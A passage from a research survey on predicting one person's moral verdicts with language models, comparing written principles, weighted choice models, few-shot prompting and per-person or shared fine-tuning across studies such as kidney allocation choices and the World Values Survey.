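Even if the encoder has captured a person's principles correctly, the decoder still has to decide which principle prevails in a conflict, which cases each principle covers, and how much of one consideration it takes to outweigh another. Ines's principle text leaves all of this open. It doesn't rank honesty against promises or define lying, so a bluff at poker or a "fine, thanks" from someone who is miserable may or may not count. Friends come before strangers for a concert ticket, but presumably not when the stranger is bleeding, and the text doesn't specify how great the stranger's need must be to come first.

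Clifford and colleagues measured how much these gaps matter. They split the decoder's work between a model called the annotator, which records which reply each principle favours, and an executor, which turns the principles into a prediction. Besides the majority vote and the model that applies the whole list (the model judge), they tried a priority vote, which follows only the applicable principle with the best record, and decision trees, which learned how to combine the votes. They tested all of these with lists of 30 principles on 18 combinations of three sets of chatbot preferences and six language models.

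They also tried a refinement procedure that tests candidate principles on a small sample, discards the poor ones, and has a model rewrite the middling ones after showing it where they succeeded and failed. Many of the rewritten principles contain exceptions, such as "except when the prompt requests brevity". Ines's clause about urgent help is the same kind of exception.

| | Original principles | Refined principles |
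|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model judge | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Agreement between judge and majority vote | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Agreement between different models on which reply a principle favours | 72.2% | 73.0% |

These figures are for held-out comparisons. The paper's abstract gives the accuracies after refinement as 67% for the judge and 66% for the vote, but the gap is about one point in both sets of figures.

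Each comparison has only two replies, so exactly one executor is right whenever the judge and the majority vote differ, and the averages show which was right more often. With the original principles, they differed on 26.6% of comparisons, and the judge was right in about 57% of those. With the refined principles, they differed on 21.6%, and the judge was right in about 52%. The judge's unstated way of combining principles therefore helped when the list was poor but added almost nothing when it was better.

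Clifford and colleagues suggest that the judge makes up for a poor list with its own preferences. For one list, DeepSeek v3.1 derived 30 principles from 520 AlpacaEval comparisons, but half of the principles each applied to about two of those comparisons or fewer. A majority vote of the principles got 61.7% of the test comparisons right. The model judge got 68.0%, the best result of any model on that dataset, and principles that almost never applied can hardly have contributed much to this. With moral verdicts, a judge that filled the gaps with popular opinion would do well on cases like the cat, and a researcher might wrongly credit Ines's principle text.

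The meaning of a single principle also depends on which model interprets it. When two different models both rated a principle as relevant, they agreed on which reply it favoured 72–73% of the time, compared with 80.5% for repeated runs of the same model. Changing the model does reduce agreement, but roughly 70% of the disagreement between models would have appeared without the change.

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, found similar disagreement about scope. They asked five models whether chatbot replies complied with 56 rules adapted from the constitution of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the scenarios. The models disagreed on a rule about desiring only humanity's benefit in over 85% of scenarios. Legal systems reduce such disagreement with conventions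 for reading statutes. When the researchers gave the models similar instructions for the five most contested rules, such as to read them narrowly by their wording or broadly by their purpose, the models usually agreed more. A researcher could add a similar instruction to Ines's principles, but models can agree on a reading of "lying" that isn't hers.

### A case that sets two principles against each other

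A decoder given Ines's finished principle text should get her original held-out cases right by almost any method. Only the principle about lying applies to the sweater case, and it favours "wrong". The cat case involves only the principle about promises, which also favours "wrong" because nobody needed urgent help.

Now suppose the researcher held back a third verdict, about a case where you keep the surprise party secret by telling your brother there isn't going to be one. Ines calls this wrong. The principle about lying supports her verdict, but the principle about promises supports "acceptable", because the lie kept the secret.

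A majority vote is tied at one each. Clifford and colleagues' program broke ties in favour of whichever reply came first, but any such rule would be arbitrary with respect to Ines's views. A priority vote needs a ranking. If the researcher used the net scores from Inverse Constitutional AI, the promise principle, once rewritten to allow for emergencies, would have four correct votes and no incorrect ones, while the lying principle would have three. The prediction would be "acceptable" only because the sample happened to contain four broken commitments and three lies. A net score measures how often a principle comes up, which may be unrelated to how strongly Ines holds it. A model judge would probably predict "acceptable" too, since most people forgive a lie about a surprise party.

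No encoder could have worked out the answer from her ten verdicts, because none of those cases sets a lie against a promise. The researcher would learn more by asking her about one case that does than by collecting many more that involve only lies or only promises. Without that extra question, the encoder could write that her verdicts leave the matter open. The decoder could then give each answer a probability near one half, which gives a much lower log loss than a confident mistake.

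### Principles with weights

An older approach deals with conflicts by attaching a number to each principle. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, applied it to the Moral Machine, an online game in which players decide whom a driverless car should spare. They used about 12.5 million decisions in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Their choice model scores each group $S$ as follows:

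$$V(S) = \sum_{c \in S} u_c + \sum_{p \in P(S)} w_p$$

The first sum adds a value $u_c$ for each kind of character in the group. The second adds a weight $w_p$ for each principle in $P(S)$, the set of principles that apply to the group. The weight expresses how much that principle matters. The larger the difference in value between the sides, the higher the model's predicted probability that a player will save the side with the higher value.

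The first version had two principles. One counted against saving a group if the car had to swerve, on the view that causing harm is worse than allowing it. The other counted against saving people crossing illegally. This model predicted 76.3% of held-out decisions. A neural network with the same inputs predicted 77.4%, but nobody could read principles from its weights.

To find out what their choice model was missing, Agrawal and colleagues looked for dilemmas on which the network's predictions were much closer to the players' choices, and sorted them by hand. In one, the car had to hit either a pregnant woman crossing illegally or a cat crossing legally. The players saved the woman 77.9% of the time. The network predicted 79.7%, but the choice model predicted only 41.1%, because it counted her jaywalking and the need for the car to swerve against her. Several dilemmas like this suggested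 the principle that people come before animals, whatever the signal shows. Another group of dilemmas suggested sparing the young when age was the main difference between the sides.

The researchers recognised these as two of six kinds of dilemma the game's designers had built into it. Adding all six to the choice model raised its accuracy to 77.1%, nearly closing the gap. The new principles still needed exceptions. For example, players were much less willing to put humans before animals when all the humans were criminals.

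This was a model of a population, and it gave every player facing the same dilemma the same prediction. Disagreement between players therefore limited its accuracy, however good its principles were. The method would also be hard to apply to one person, because the network outperformed the choice models only when trained on more than 100,000 decisions.

Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted individual weights to far fewer choices, only 20 per participant. Their model uses the same ten dimensions for everyone, which a language model condensed from reasons for and against the options, and only the weights differ between people. Among the 153 participants who gave choices and no corrections, it predicted held-out choices 8.1 percentage points better than a model with ten random dimensions. This shows that sensible dimensions help a model learn from little data, but not how much of the accuracy came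 from fitting the weights to each person, because the random-dimension model also used each person's choices.

In the other groups, confirming or removing the system's inferences added a further 4.5 points, and adjusting their strength added 2.3. The corrections helped most after only a few choices. Weights like these would produce an answer in the surprise-party case, though perhaps not the right one. However, a fixed set of dimensions can't express a new exception, which a written principle can state in four or five words.

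### How principle texts go wrong

A principle can be accurate without being informative about the person. "Breaking a promise for no good reason is wrong" would pass the tests on Ines's ten cases and correctly predict her verdict about the cat, but almost everyone would agree with it. A verdict that everybody shares counts as much toward the net score as one that sets her apart. This problem is present when another participant's principle text predicts her verdicts about as well as her own does. Candidate principles could instead be scored only on cases where she disagreed with the majority, or be required to distinguish her from other people, as Ju and colleagues do.

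Asking Ines whether she agrees with a principle won't expose the problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that most people endorse abstract principles when asked, sometimes without having seriously considered them. People's ratings may also be too coarse to separate good principles from mediocre ones. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), participants rated 20 individual principles, some from Inverse Constitutional AI and some from a method grounded in people's stated reasons, and the two sets differed significantly on only one of seven qualities. In a parallel experiment on choosing films, Wojtowicz and colleagues found that participants who had confirmed or removed inferences preferred the resulting summaries, although the corrections hadn't improved predictions.

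Principles can also fit one case too closely. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) reports that Inverse Constitutional AI often wrote rules tailored to the comparison they came from, and that picking a rule at random from each cluster could select these rules. It instead takes the rule nearest the cluster's centre. One list in Clifford and colleagues' paper includes an instruction to choose the reply that "avoids mentioning previous recipe failures". Rules like this apply to very few cases, and their high accuracy on those cases may be misleading. In the DeepSeek list where half the principles hardly ever applied, the average principle was right on 88% of the training comparisons it covered, but only 59% of new ones.

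Very different lists of principles can fit the same verdicts, and this is the hardest failure to notice. Clifford and colleagues had two models derive principles from the same conversations in PRISM, a dataset of chatbot preferences. DeepSeek's list emphasised relationships and understanding the user's concerns, while GPT-4o-mini's emphasised inviting further discussion and giving practical advice. With these lists, the model judges predicted 65.7% and 66.0% of the test choices, respectively. These results give no reason to prefer either list as the explanation for people's choices, and Findeis and colleagues warn that even an accurate list can't show which principles someone actually used.

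The same thing can happen with Ines. She condemned lies to a colleague, a host and a friend's boss, none of whom is a relative, so "Lying to people outside the family is wrong" fits her ten verdicts exactly as well as "Lying is wrong even when it is kind". But the two rules lead to different predictions when her grandmother asks about the sweater. Running the encoder several times and comparing the predictions on new cases would reveal the ambiguity, if at least one run produced the rule about family. Her verdict on almost any lie to a relative would then help to decide between the rules.

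## Giving the model the person's verdicts as examples

In few-shot prompting, the model works directly from Ines's ten verdicts, so nobody has to choose between the principles "Lying is wrong even when it is kind" and "Lying to people outside the family is wrong". The model's weights don't change, so whatever it learns about her is lost when the prompt ends.

### Overriding the model's own leaning

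*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two uses of examples in a prompt. In capability elicitation, the examples mostly show the model which task to do. Three English sentences with their French translations do this for a model that can already translate. In in-context steerability, the examples have to change the answer the model would otherwise have given. Predicting Ines's judgments requires this second use. If a model leans towards "acceptable" in the sweater case, what she said about a haircut and a bland meal has to change its answer.

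Probability theory provides a standard for how far the model's prediction should move. Suppose that 20% of people are strict about white lies and call any given one wrong 90% of the time, while everyone else calls it wrong 15% of the time. With no other information, the probability of "wrong" in the sweater case is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.30. Ines is six times as likely to condemn a given white lie if she is strict, so each one she condemns multiplies the odds that she is strict by six.

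| Verdicts seen | Probability that Ines is strict | Probability of "wrong" in the sweater case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 30% |
| Haircut | 60% | 60% |
| Haircut and bland meal | 90% | 82.5% |

The prediction depends heavily on the assumed share of strict people. If that share were only 1%, the same two verdicts would raise the probability that Ines is strict to 27% and the probability of "wrong" to 35%, so the prediction would still be "acceptable".

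Language models don't do this sum explicitly, but researchers can compare them with a program that does. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) uses a task in which an assistant recommends one of three flights to a user in each of five rounds. It compares the models' choices and their beliefs about the user with those of an ideal assistant. Comparing beliefs is useful here because a model could learn correctly from Ines's verdicts and still mispredict her if it started with the wrong beliefs about people.

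Training a raw language model to be a chatbot seems to make its leanings harder to shift. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues tested three families of small open models before and after this training. Many of their tasks involved predicting one person's opinions or ratings from earlier ones. The training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On tests of general ability, which also came with examples, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. The researchers suggest that chatbot training may create very strong leanings, but they didn't test this against their other explanations, such as too much practice on questions with a single right answer.

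Accuracy alone understates how much chatbot training harms these predictions. When Google's Gemma model predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, chatbot training lowered its accuracy only from 42.1% to 40.4% but raised its log loss from 1.50 to 4.10, because the model became much more confident in its wrong answers.

### What goes into the prompt

A researcher has to decide how many verdicts to include, which ones, in what order, and whether to add the person's reasons. Much of the practical experience with these choices comes from *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a competition that included predicting how particular annotators had labelled text, for instance whether they judged a remark sarcastic.

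One entry, *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), included as many of the annotator's past ratings as would fit in the prompt. Its limit of 3,000 tokens (short words or parts of words) allowed 16 to 35 examples, depending on the dataset. Current models accept much longer prompts, so the number of moral verdicts included is usually limited by how many the person has given. The entry also included the annotators' written explanations, because these might help with new items. For example, Ines's explanation that "she had promised a date" would show why Ines condemned the late book, which her verdict alone does not.

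Another entry, *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), focused on how to choose the examples. A program can pick a person's past verdicts at random, pick the cases most like the new one, or balance the labels so that "wrong" and "acceptable" appear equally often. Balancing stops the model from repeating the most common label, but it hides how severe the person is. Ines condemned six of her ten cases, but a balanced sample of eight would contain four of each verdict.

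The order of the examples can affect a model's predictions, though it shouldn't. Dickerson and colleagues asked models for their own choices in 14 kidney cases in a single conversation, so earlier questions and answers stayed in the context much as examples do. Shuffling the questions changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's preferred patient in 43% of the cases, but didn't change the preferred patient in any case for three other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. A researcher can protect against order effects by repeating each prediction with the examples in several orders and averaging the probabilities.

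### Twenty kidney choices

Dickerson and colleagues also tested few-shot prediction of individual moral choices. They used 40 kidney transplant choices from each of 132 respondents. The prompt explained the transplant decision, told the model to represent a user's values, and listed 20 of that user's earlier choices. The model then had to choose as that user would in the other 20 cases. The researchers ran the same test without the examples, and repeated both tests with data from a version of the task in which people could also flip a coin.

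| Model | Two options, no examples | Two options, 20 examples | With coin flip, no examples | With coin flip, 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56.3% | 57.5% | 45.9% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.2% | 64.1% | 51.6% | 54.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5% | 64.2% | 47.2% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 57.2% | 47.5% | 44.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.5% | 51.0% | 40.6% | 42.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.2% | 58.0% | 44.5% | 47.2% |
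| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.9% | 54.4% | 48.2% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.9% | 61.0% | 46.6% | 47.4% |
| Average of the eight | 58.6% | 58.4% | 46.5% | 47.8% |
| Decision tree fitted to the 20 choices | – | 76.6% | – | 71.1% |
| Small neural network fitted to the 20 choices | – | 82.4% | – | 76.1% |

On the two-option task, the examples helped four models and hurt four, and the average hardly changed. Most of the changes are small enough to be mainly noise, since each average has a standard error of about one point. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by much, gaining 5.8 points on one version of the task and 7.1 on the other. DeepSeek-V3 lost nearly as much on both, so examples can also make predictions consistently worse.

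The decision tree, which sorts cases with a short series of yes-or-no questions, and the small neural network started with no knowledge of kidneys or people. They learned from the same 20 choices and did far better than the language models, so the examples contained plenty of information about each person that the language models failed to use.

### Fine-tuning on everyone's choices

In a separate experiment in the same paper, Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on each of the 132 people's first 30 choices, 3,960 in total, and tested them on each person's last 10. Accuracy on the two-option task rose sharply.

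| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.3% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58.0% | 76.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.1% | 72.1% |

The fine-tuned model was trained on everyone's pooled choices, and the input the paper describes contains only the task and the two patients, with nothing to identify the respondent. The model is therefore a no-person baseline that has learned how this group of people tends to choose. The result doesn't show that fine-tuning is better than few-shot prompting at predicting individuals.

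Gemma 3 27B was tested in both experiments. It scored 51.0%, about chance, with 20 of a person's own choices in the prompt, and 72.1% after training on everybody's choices. A decision tree and a small neural network fitted to the pooled choices reached 77.6% and 76.6%. Predicting from popular opinion can therefore score nearly 20 points higher than the language models did without examples. Almost any respondent's 20 choices should have helped the models, if only by showing how people in general weigh drinking against dependents. The models therefore missed more than what is distinctive about one person.

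The person's own choices seem to add something beyond popular opinion. The neural network fitted to one person's 20 choices scored 82.4%, nearly six points more than the network fitted to 3,960 pooled choices. But the decision tree showed no such advantage. The two experiments also used different test choices, so the six-point gap is only a rough measure of the benefit.

Fine-tuning also taught the models to predict coin flips, but they couldn't reliably tell when the person would flip one. More than 60% of the coin flips they predicted were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the person's actual coin flips.

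### Why the examples did so little

Part of the explanation may be that the kidney cases are unusually well suited to small statistical models. A patient is three numbers, and a person's preferences might come down to three weights:

$$P(\text{A gets the kidney}) = \sigma\big(w_1\,\Delta_{\text{age}} + w_2\,\Delta_{\text{drinks}} + w_3\,\Delta_{\text{dependents}}\big)$$

Each $\Delta$ is the difference between patient A and patient B, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. A standard program can estimate three weights from 20 choices in a fraction of a second. A language model has to get the same result from 20 short paragraphs, with no instruction to estimate weights.

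In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) fitted separate models to each of 55 people from the earlier research on the stability of kidney choices, who had judged pairs of patients described by four or five attributes. Logistic regression, which uses a formula like the one above, predicted about 90% of held-out choices. The researchers' own models did equally well and also revealed rules that a weighted sum can't express. One participant treated any number of dependents as nearly the same, and cared how long a patient would live only if the patient had none. These people had judged many more pairs than Dickerson and colleagues' respondents, so their scores aren't comparable with the earlier 82.4%.

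Ines's cases are described in words, which a language model can read directly. To fit a small model, someone would have to decide which features matter, such as whether a case involves a lie, a promise or an emergency, and record them for each case. Ten verdicts would support very few features. Small models' success on the kidney cases is therefore weak evidence of how they would compare with language models on broken promises and white lies.

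The models' own leanings may also have outweighed the examples, as the results on chatbot training suggest. Raters' examples did prove informative in the value profiles study, but the researchers had fine-tuned the decoder to use them. A chatbot without that fine-tuning may not be good at using the information in examples.

Two details of the kidney experiment may have lowered the model's accuracy. The study sampled answers at random in proportion to the model's probabilities, which lowers accuracy whenever the model is unsure. By default, it also kept earlier questions and answers in the conversation. If it did so here, the prompt for the last prediction contained 20 real choices and 19 of the model's own guesses, and the model could have imitated those guesses.

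The eight models date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable of the eight, was the only one that clearly improved, which is a reason to expect newer models to do better. It still scored 12 points lower than a decision tree.

### Adding the person's reasons

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested which information is worth collecting from people in addition to their verdicts. Its 32 trained annotators compared pairs of chatbot replies and judged either which was more helpful or which was less harmful, or said they had no preference. Each annotator gave 100 judgments per task, and 10 did both tasks, so each task had 21 annotators. The researchers drew examples from 40 of a person's judgments and tested predictions on the other 60.

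The researchers recorded how annotators used the screen, including what they clicked and how long they looked at it. Annotators then watched a replay of their session and explained their decisions aloud. The prompts contained one, two, four or eight examples, with or without each kind of extra information. Four models from 2024 and 2025 predicted first whether the person had a preference and then, if so, which reply they preferred.

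| What the model received | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Judgments only | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Judgments and screen activity | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Judgments and spoken reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Judgments, screen activity and spoken reasons | 46.9% | 51.0% |

Random guessing among the three possible answers would score 33%. Adding reasons to the judgments helped most, though the improvement over judgments alone was statistically significant only for helpfulness. Adding screen activity made predictions worse on average. Going from one example to four raised accuracy by 5.6 points on harmlessness and 2.8 on helpfulness, but eight examples were hardly better than four.

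The best overall setup, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and reasons, beat the same model without examples by 9.9 points on harmlessness and 5.8 on helpfulness. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the setup was one of the best of 64 combinations. After correction for the number of comparisons, only three combinations showed a significant gain on harmlessness, and none did on helpfulness.

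Reasons took about five times as long per item to collect as screen activity, which the software logged while people worked. He, Qi and colleagues acknowledge that people may also partly invent their reasons after the fact. This matters less for predicting verdicts than for explaining them. If Ines says that she condemned the haircut lie because "a lie is a lie", that reason helps to predict her verdict on the sweater even if it played no part in her original judgment.

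To check that the improvement was specific to the person, the researchers also gave the models other annotators' examples. A person's own examples did better by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. On harmlessness, there was no advantage with one example, but it reached about four points with four or eight. On helpfulness, it was about four points regardless of the number of examples. This is evidence that the models learned something about individuals from examples; the kidney experiment found little evidence of this.

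But a much simpler predictor, which always gave each annotator's most common answer, did about as well. On the items where a majority of annotators agreed, it scored 50.2% on harmlessness and 46.4% on helpfulness, compared with 49.0% and 52.7% for the language models. Neither difference was significant in the researchers' tests.

The researchers' choice of examples may help explain this. Without examples, the models almost never predicted "no preference" on harmlessness, although people gave that answer 43.9% of the time. With examples, the models predicted it in 10–20% of cases. The simple predictor used how often each person had no preference, but the prompts couldn't show this because, wherever possible, they contained equal numbers of judgments with and without a preference.

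### Who was hardest to predict

Average accuracy for individual annotators ranged from 37.5% to 56.5% on harmlessness and from 38.6% to 65.5% on helpfulness. People who often had no preference were much harder to predict on helpfulness (the correlation with accuracy was −0.89), but this made little difference on harmlessness. People who often disagreed with the other annotators were harder to predict on both tasks. Ines might be one of these people, since her views on white lies are unusual.

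He, Qi and colleagues looked separately at the judgments in which someone departed from the majority, about a fifth of the total. The models got 36–37% of these right. A predictor that always gave the majority answer would by definition get none right, so a more useful comparison is random guessing, which would get a third. The models did better relative to chance when they also departed from the majority on these items, picking the person's actual answer 62–63% of the time, where chance would be 50%.

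Being easy to predict didn't seem to be a fixed trait. Among the 10 people who did both tasks, prediction accuracy on one was almost unrelated to accuracy on the other, but those who often had no preference on one task tended to show the same pattern on the other. Ten people are too few to be sure of either result. The study also had no retest, so some people who were hard to predict may simply have been inconsistent.

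### Choosing the fewest examples that suffice

If four examples do as well as eight, it may be better to choose a few carefully. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is Personal*, trained a small program to do this. For each new request, a search engine finds up to 20 of the user's past records that resemble it. The program then adds records to the prompt one at a time until it estimates that another wouldn't be worth including. It may also include none. It tries to maximise

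$$J(S) = g(S) + \beta\,p(S) - \lambda\,c(S)$$

where $S$ is the ordered list of records chosen so far. The gain $g(S)$ measures how much those records raise the probability of the user's actual answer compared with a prompt that has no records. The cost $c(S)$ is the extra length of the prompt, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set how much the other terms count.

The term $p(S)$ measures whether the records are personal. During training, the researchers replaced a record with one from another user that matched it in topic, length and relevance to the request, and checked how much of the benefit remained. If Ines's verdict on the haircut improves the prediction for the sweater, but a stranger's verdict on a similar lie improves it just as much, the model has learned nothing specific to Ines from hers. Records get credit under $p(S)$ only if the whole list also works better than an empty one. Otherwise,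 a harmful list could score well because other people's records do even more harm.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on six tasks from LaMP, the personalisation benchmark, including tagging films, predicting product ratings and writing headlines. On every task it beat eight other ways of selecting or using records, usually by a point or two. On average it added 510 tokens to the prompt, compared with 905 for the strongest alternative.

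Adding more records often made the answers worse. With a fixed number of records, overall quality was highest at five and slightly lower at ten, and the share of answers that were worse than with no records rose from 23.2% to 31.7%. When the researchers made the program add three more records past the point where it would have stopped, the result got worse in 35.9% of cases and better in 9.9%.

Much of the benefit didn't depend on the records being the user's own. The user's records raised the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.041 per token, and matched records from other users raised it by 0.024, more than half as much. The personal share of the benefit could be larger or smaller for moral verdicts, but comparing Ines's examples only with an empty prompt wouldn't measure it.

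Choosing examples by similarity is especially risky with moral cases, because cases about the same topic may depend on different principles. For the lie about the surprise party, a search engine would probably find the cases about the friend's secret that you passed on to your husband and the neighbour who asked about a divorce. Ines's verdicts on those two cases favour keeping secrets, which suggests she would find the lie "acceptable". She actually judged it "wrong", and the evidence for that verdict is in the cases about the haircut, the bland meal and the call to a friend's boss, which have little to do with parties or secrets. A researcher with only ten verdicts can avoid this problem by including them all, but with several hundred, the choice of examples could determine the prediction.

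## Training a model on verdicts

Fine-tuning stores what a model learns in its weights, so the information remains available in later prompts. Researchers use the term for two different designs. Some train a separate model on each person's verdicts. Others train a single model on many people's verdicts, and that model learns to use information about whoever is judging.

### Two designs

With a model for each person, training looks for the weights $\theta_u$ that make person $u$'s own $n_u$ verdicts as probable as possible:

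$$\min_{\theta_u}\; -\sum_{i=1}^{n_u} \log p_{\theta_u}(y_{u,i} \mid x_{u,i})$$

Ines's ten verdicts would be the whole training set. To predict the eleventh, a researcher would give the model only the new case, because what it learned about her is already in its weights.

A shared model has one set of weights $\theta$ for everybody, and the information about each person, $g_u$, is part of the input:

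$$\min_{\theta}\; -\sum_{u}\sum_{i} \log p_{\theta}(y_{u,i} \mid x_{u,i},\, g_u)$$

$g_u$ can be some of the person's other verdicts, a principle text or a persona. Sorensen and colleagues trained the decoder in their value profiles study this way. If $g_u$ is empty, the model is a baseline with no information about the person. Dickerson and colleagues trained such baselines when they fine-tuned models on kidney allocation choices pooled across people.

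The shared design can serve someone with few verdicts because it learns from other people what a verdict implies. The earlier calculation about the sweater lie used two numbers: how many people are strict about white lies, and how much more often they condemn one than other people do. Both can be estimated from the verdicts of thousands of other people, but not from ten verdicts from Ines alone. Once the model has been trained on those people's verdicts, it needs only hers in its input, with no further change to its weights.

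### Low-rank adapters

In both designs, researchers usually train only an adapter, and the most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. For a matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + sAB$$

The matrix $A$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $B$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $s$ is a fixed scaling factor. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. The rank $r$ is small, so the adapter can change the full matrix's output in at most $r$ independent directions. If $d$ and $k$ are both 4,096, the full matrix has 16.8 million numbers and a rank-8 adapter has 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

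*Aplaud* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) predicted individuals' answers to opinion surveys from 20 to 40 of their other answers. A separate rank-64 adapter for each person would have had 5.2 million numbers in every layer of the model, enough to memorise 40 answers without learning anything that applies to a new question.

Their alternative combines the two designs. They first train one adapter on everybody's answers and rewrite it as $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ contain the directions in which it changes the model and $\Sigma$ contains their strengths. They then keep the directions fixed and fit a small correction for each person:

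$$W_u = W_0 + s\,U(\Sigma + M_u)V^\top + a_u b_u^\top$$

The matrix $M_u$ strengthens, weakens or mixes the shared directions, and the last term adds one direction specific to the person. These personal parts are about 2% of the size of a full adapter. The table shows accuracy with Llama 2 7B, a small open model, and with GPT-5, which had no extra training but was given the person's five most relevant earlier answers.

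| Survey | One adapter for everybody | Full adapter per person | Shared directions with a compressed personal correction | GPT-5 with five answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and leadership | 63.9% | 66.5% | 68.3% | 63.8% |
| Trust in science | 70.5% | 75.5% | 79.7% | 70.0% |
| Family and relationships | 57.7% | 61.0% | 63.8% | 61.7% |
| Economic inequality | 46.2% | 50.1% | 51.8% | 52.1% |
| General Social Survey | 37.9% | 37.0% | 39.7% | 51.1% |

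The small correction beat the full personal adapter on all five surveys. On the last one, a stronger model with no fine-tuning beat both by more than 11 points. The apparent benefit of personal training also depends on which shared adapter it is compared with. A single shared adapter trained with AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA, scored 77.8% on trust in science, higher than the full personal adapters. With a different base model, Mistral 7B, a shared AdaLoRA adapter scored 56.5% on the General Social Survey, higher than any of the personal methods.

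### How little has to be personal

Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, trained only eight numbers for each person, compared with 4.19 million for a full personal adapter. Their system, LINEUP, has a bank of 32 small adapters trained on many users. It uses a new user's history to choose candidates from the bank, and uses the request to help decide how to combine them. It then fits the user's eight numbers.

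On a film-tagging task, a model with no information about the user scored 47.0%, full personal adapters scored 61.9% and LINEUP scored 64.5%. LINEUP still scored 63.4% without the eight numbers, so nearly all of its improvement came without training on the user. But it did need the user's history. When the researchers replaced the candidates chosen from that history with random ones, accuracy fell to 49.7%.

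LINEUP still outperformed personal adapters when users had very little history. With a single past record, it classified news articles with 80.6% accuracy, compared with 79.3% for personal adapters. *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) presents a related design, in which a trained encoder infers a small set of numbers from a few interactions and uses them to set a shared adapter. Film tags and news categories are very different from moral verdicts, but learning from Ines's ten verdicts also means learning from a short history.

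### Individual models of moral dilemmas

*When Proxy Agents Disagree, Do Humans Mirror?* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of personal fine-tuning on moral verdicts. The researchers took 600 everyday dilemmas from the DailyDilemmas dataset and reserved 120 for testing. Each of 200 participants answered "yes" or "no" to 300 dilemmas: 230 from the training set, 60 from the test set and 10 attention checks with near-universal answers.

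The researchers first trained a group model on the choices of 120 participants. They used BERT, a much smaller and older language model than those behind chatbots. To make each individual model, they trained the group model further on about 200 of one person's answers, mixed with some from other people.

| Model | Accuracy on the person's own data | Accuracy on the group's data |
|---|---|---|
| Group model | 60.2% | 59.5% |
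| Individual models | 63.4% | 59.6% |

The individual models did 3.2 points better on the person's own data, though a figure caption gives the average gain as 2 points. Either gain is small for 200 answers. The individual models did no better on the group's data, which suggests that the further training taught them about the person rather than about dilemmas in general. The paper gives no score for a constant guess, so it's unclear how much even the group model had learned. The researchers also didn't test few-shot prompting or written principles on the same people.

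Individual models did better than the group model only on the dilemmas that divided participants most, and slightly worse on the others. When nearly everyone agrees, there is little to learn from a person's own answers, and training on them can add noise.

A second experiment gives better evidence that the models had learned about individuals. For pairs of participants, the researchers selected dilemmas on which the two people's models predicted opposite answers, then asked both people about them. The pairs disagreed 6 percentage points more often than on dilemmas selected with a model without this training. When they did disagree, both people gave the answers their own models had predicted 77% of the time, compared with 48% for the untrained model. Popular opinion can't explain this result, because it would predict the same answer for both people.

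### Learning from the World Values Survey

Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test of the shared design, on attitudes rather than verdicts about cases. Their paper, *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, turns the World Values Survey into a benchmark called IndieValueCatalog, which covers about 93,000 people and 253 questions on subjects such as religion, trust, migration and ethics. Each answer becomes a statement, such as "I feel very secure these days". The "refined" version keeps every level of agreement, while the "polar" version merges answers that lean the same way.

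The researchers held out 800 people. A model received up to 200 of a person's statements and had to pick the person's answers to 39 other questions. They repeated this with three different sets of 39 questions and averaged the results.

They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on other people's answers to make a series of models called IndieValueReasoner. Each training example contained 50 to 200 of one person's statements and asked for that person's answer to another question. The best version used 1,600 examples for each of the 253 questions, or about 400,000 in total.

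| Predictor | Polar | Refined |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o, nothing about the person | 54.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o, 200 statements | 63.5% | 35.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 200 statements, no training | 54.3% | 38.0% |
| Majority answer to each question | 65.0% | 48.7% |
| Majority answer among the most similar people | 73.7% | 59.5% |
| Best IndieValueReasoner, 200 statements | 74.7% | 60.6% |

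With 200 statements, GPT-4o improved by almost nine points on the polar version but still did slightly worse than always predicting the majority answer, which uses no information about the person. On the questions about ethical values and norms, which are the closest to moral verdicts, its score rose from 65.5% to 77.8%.

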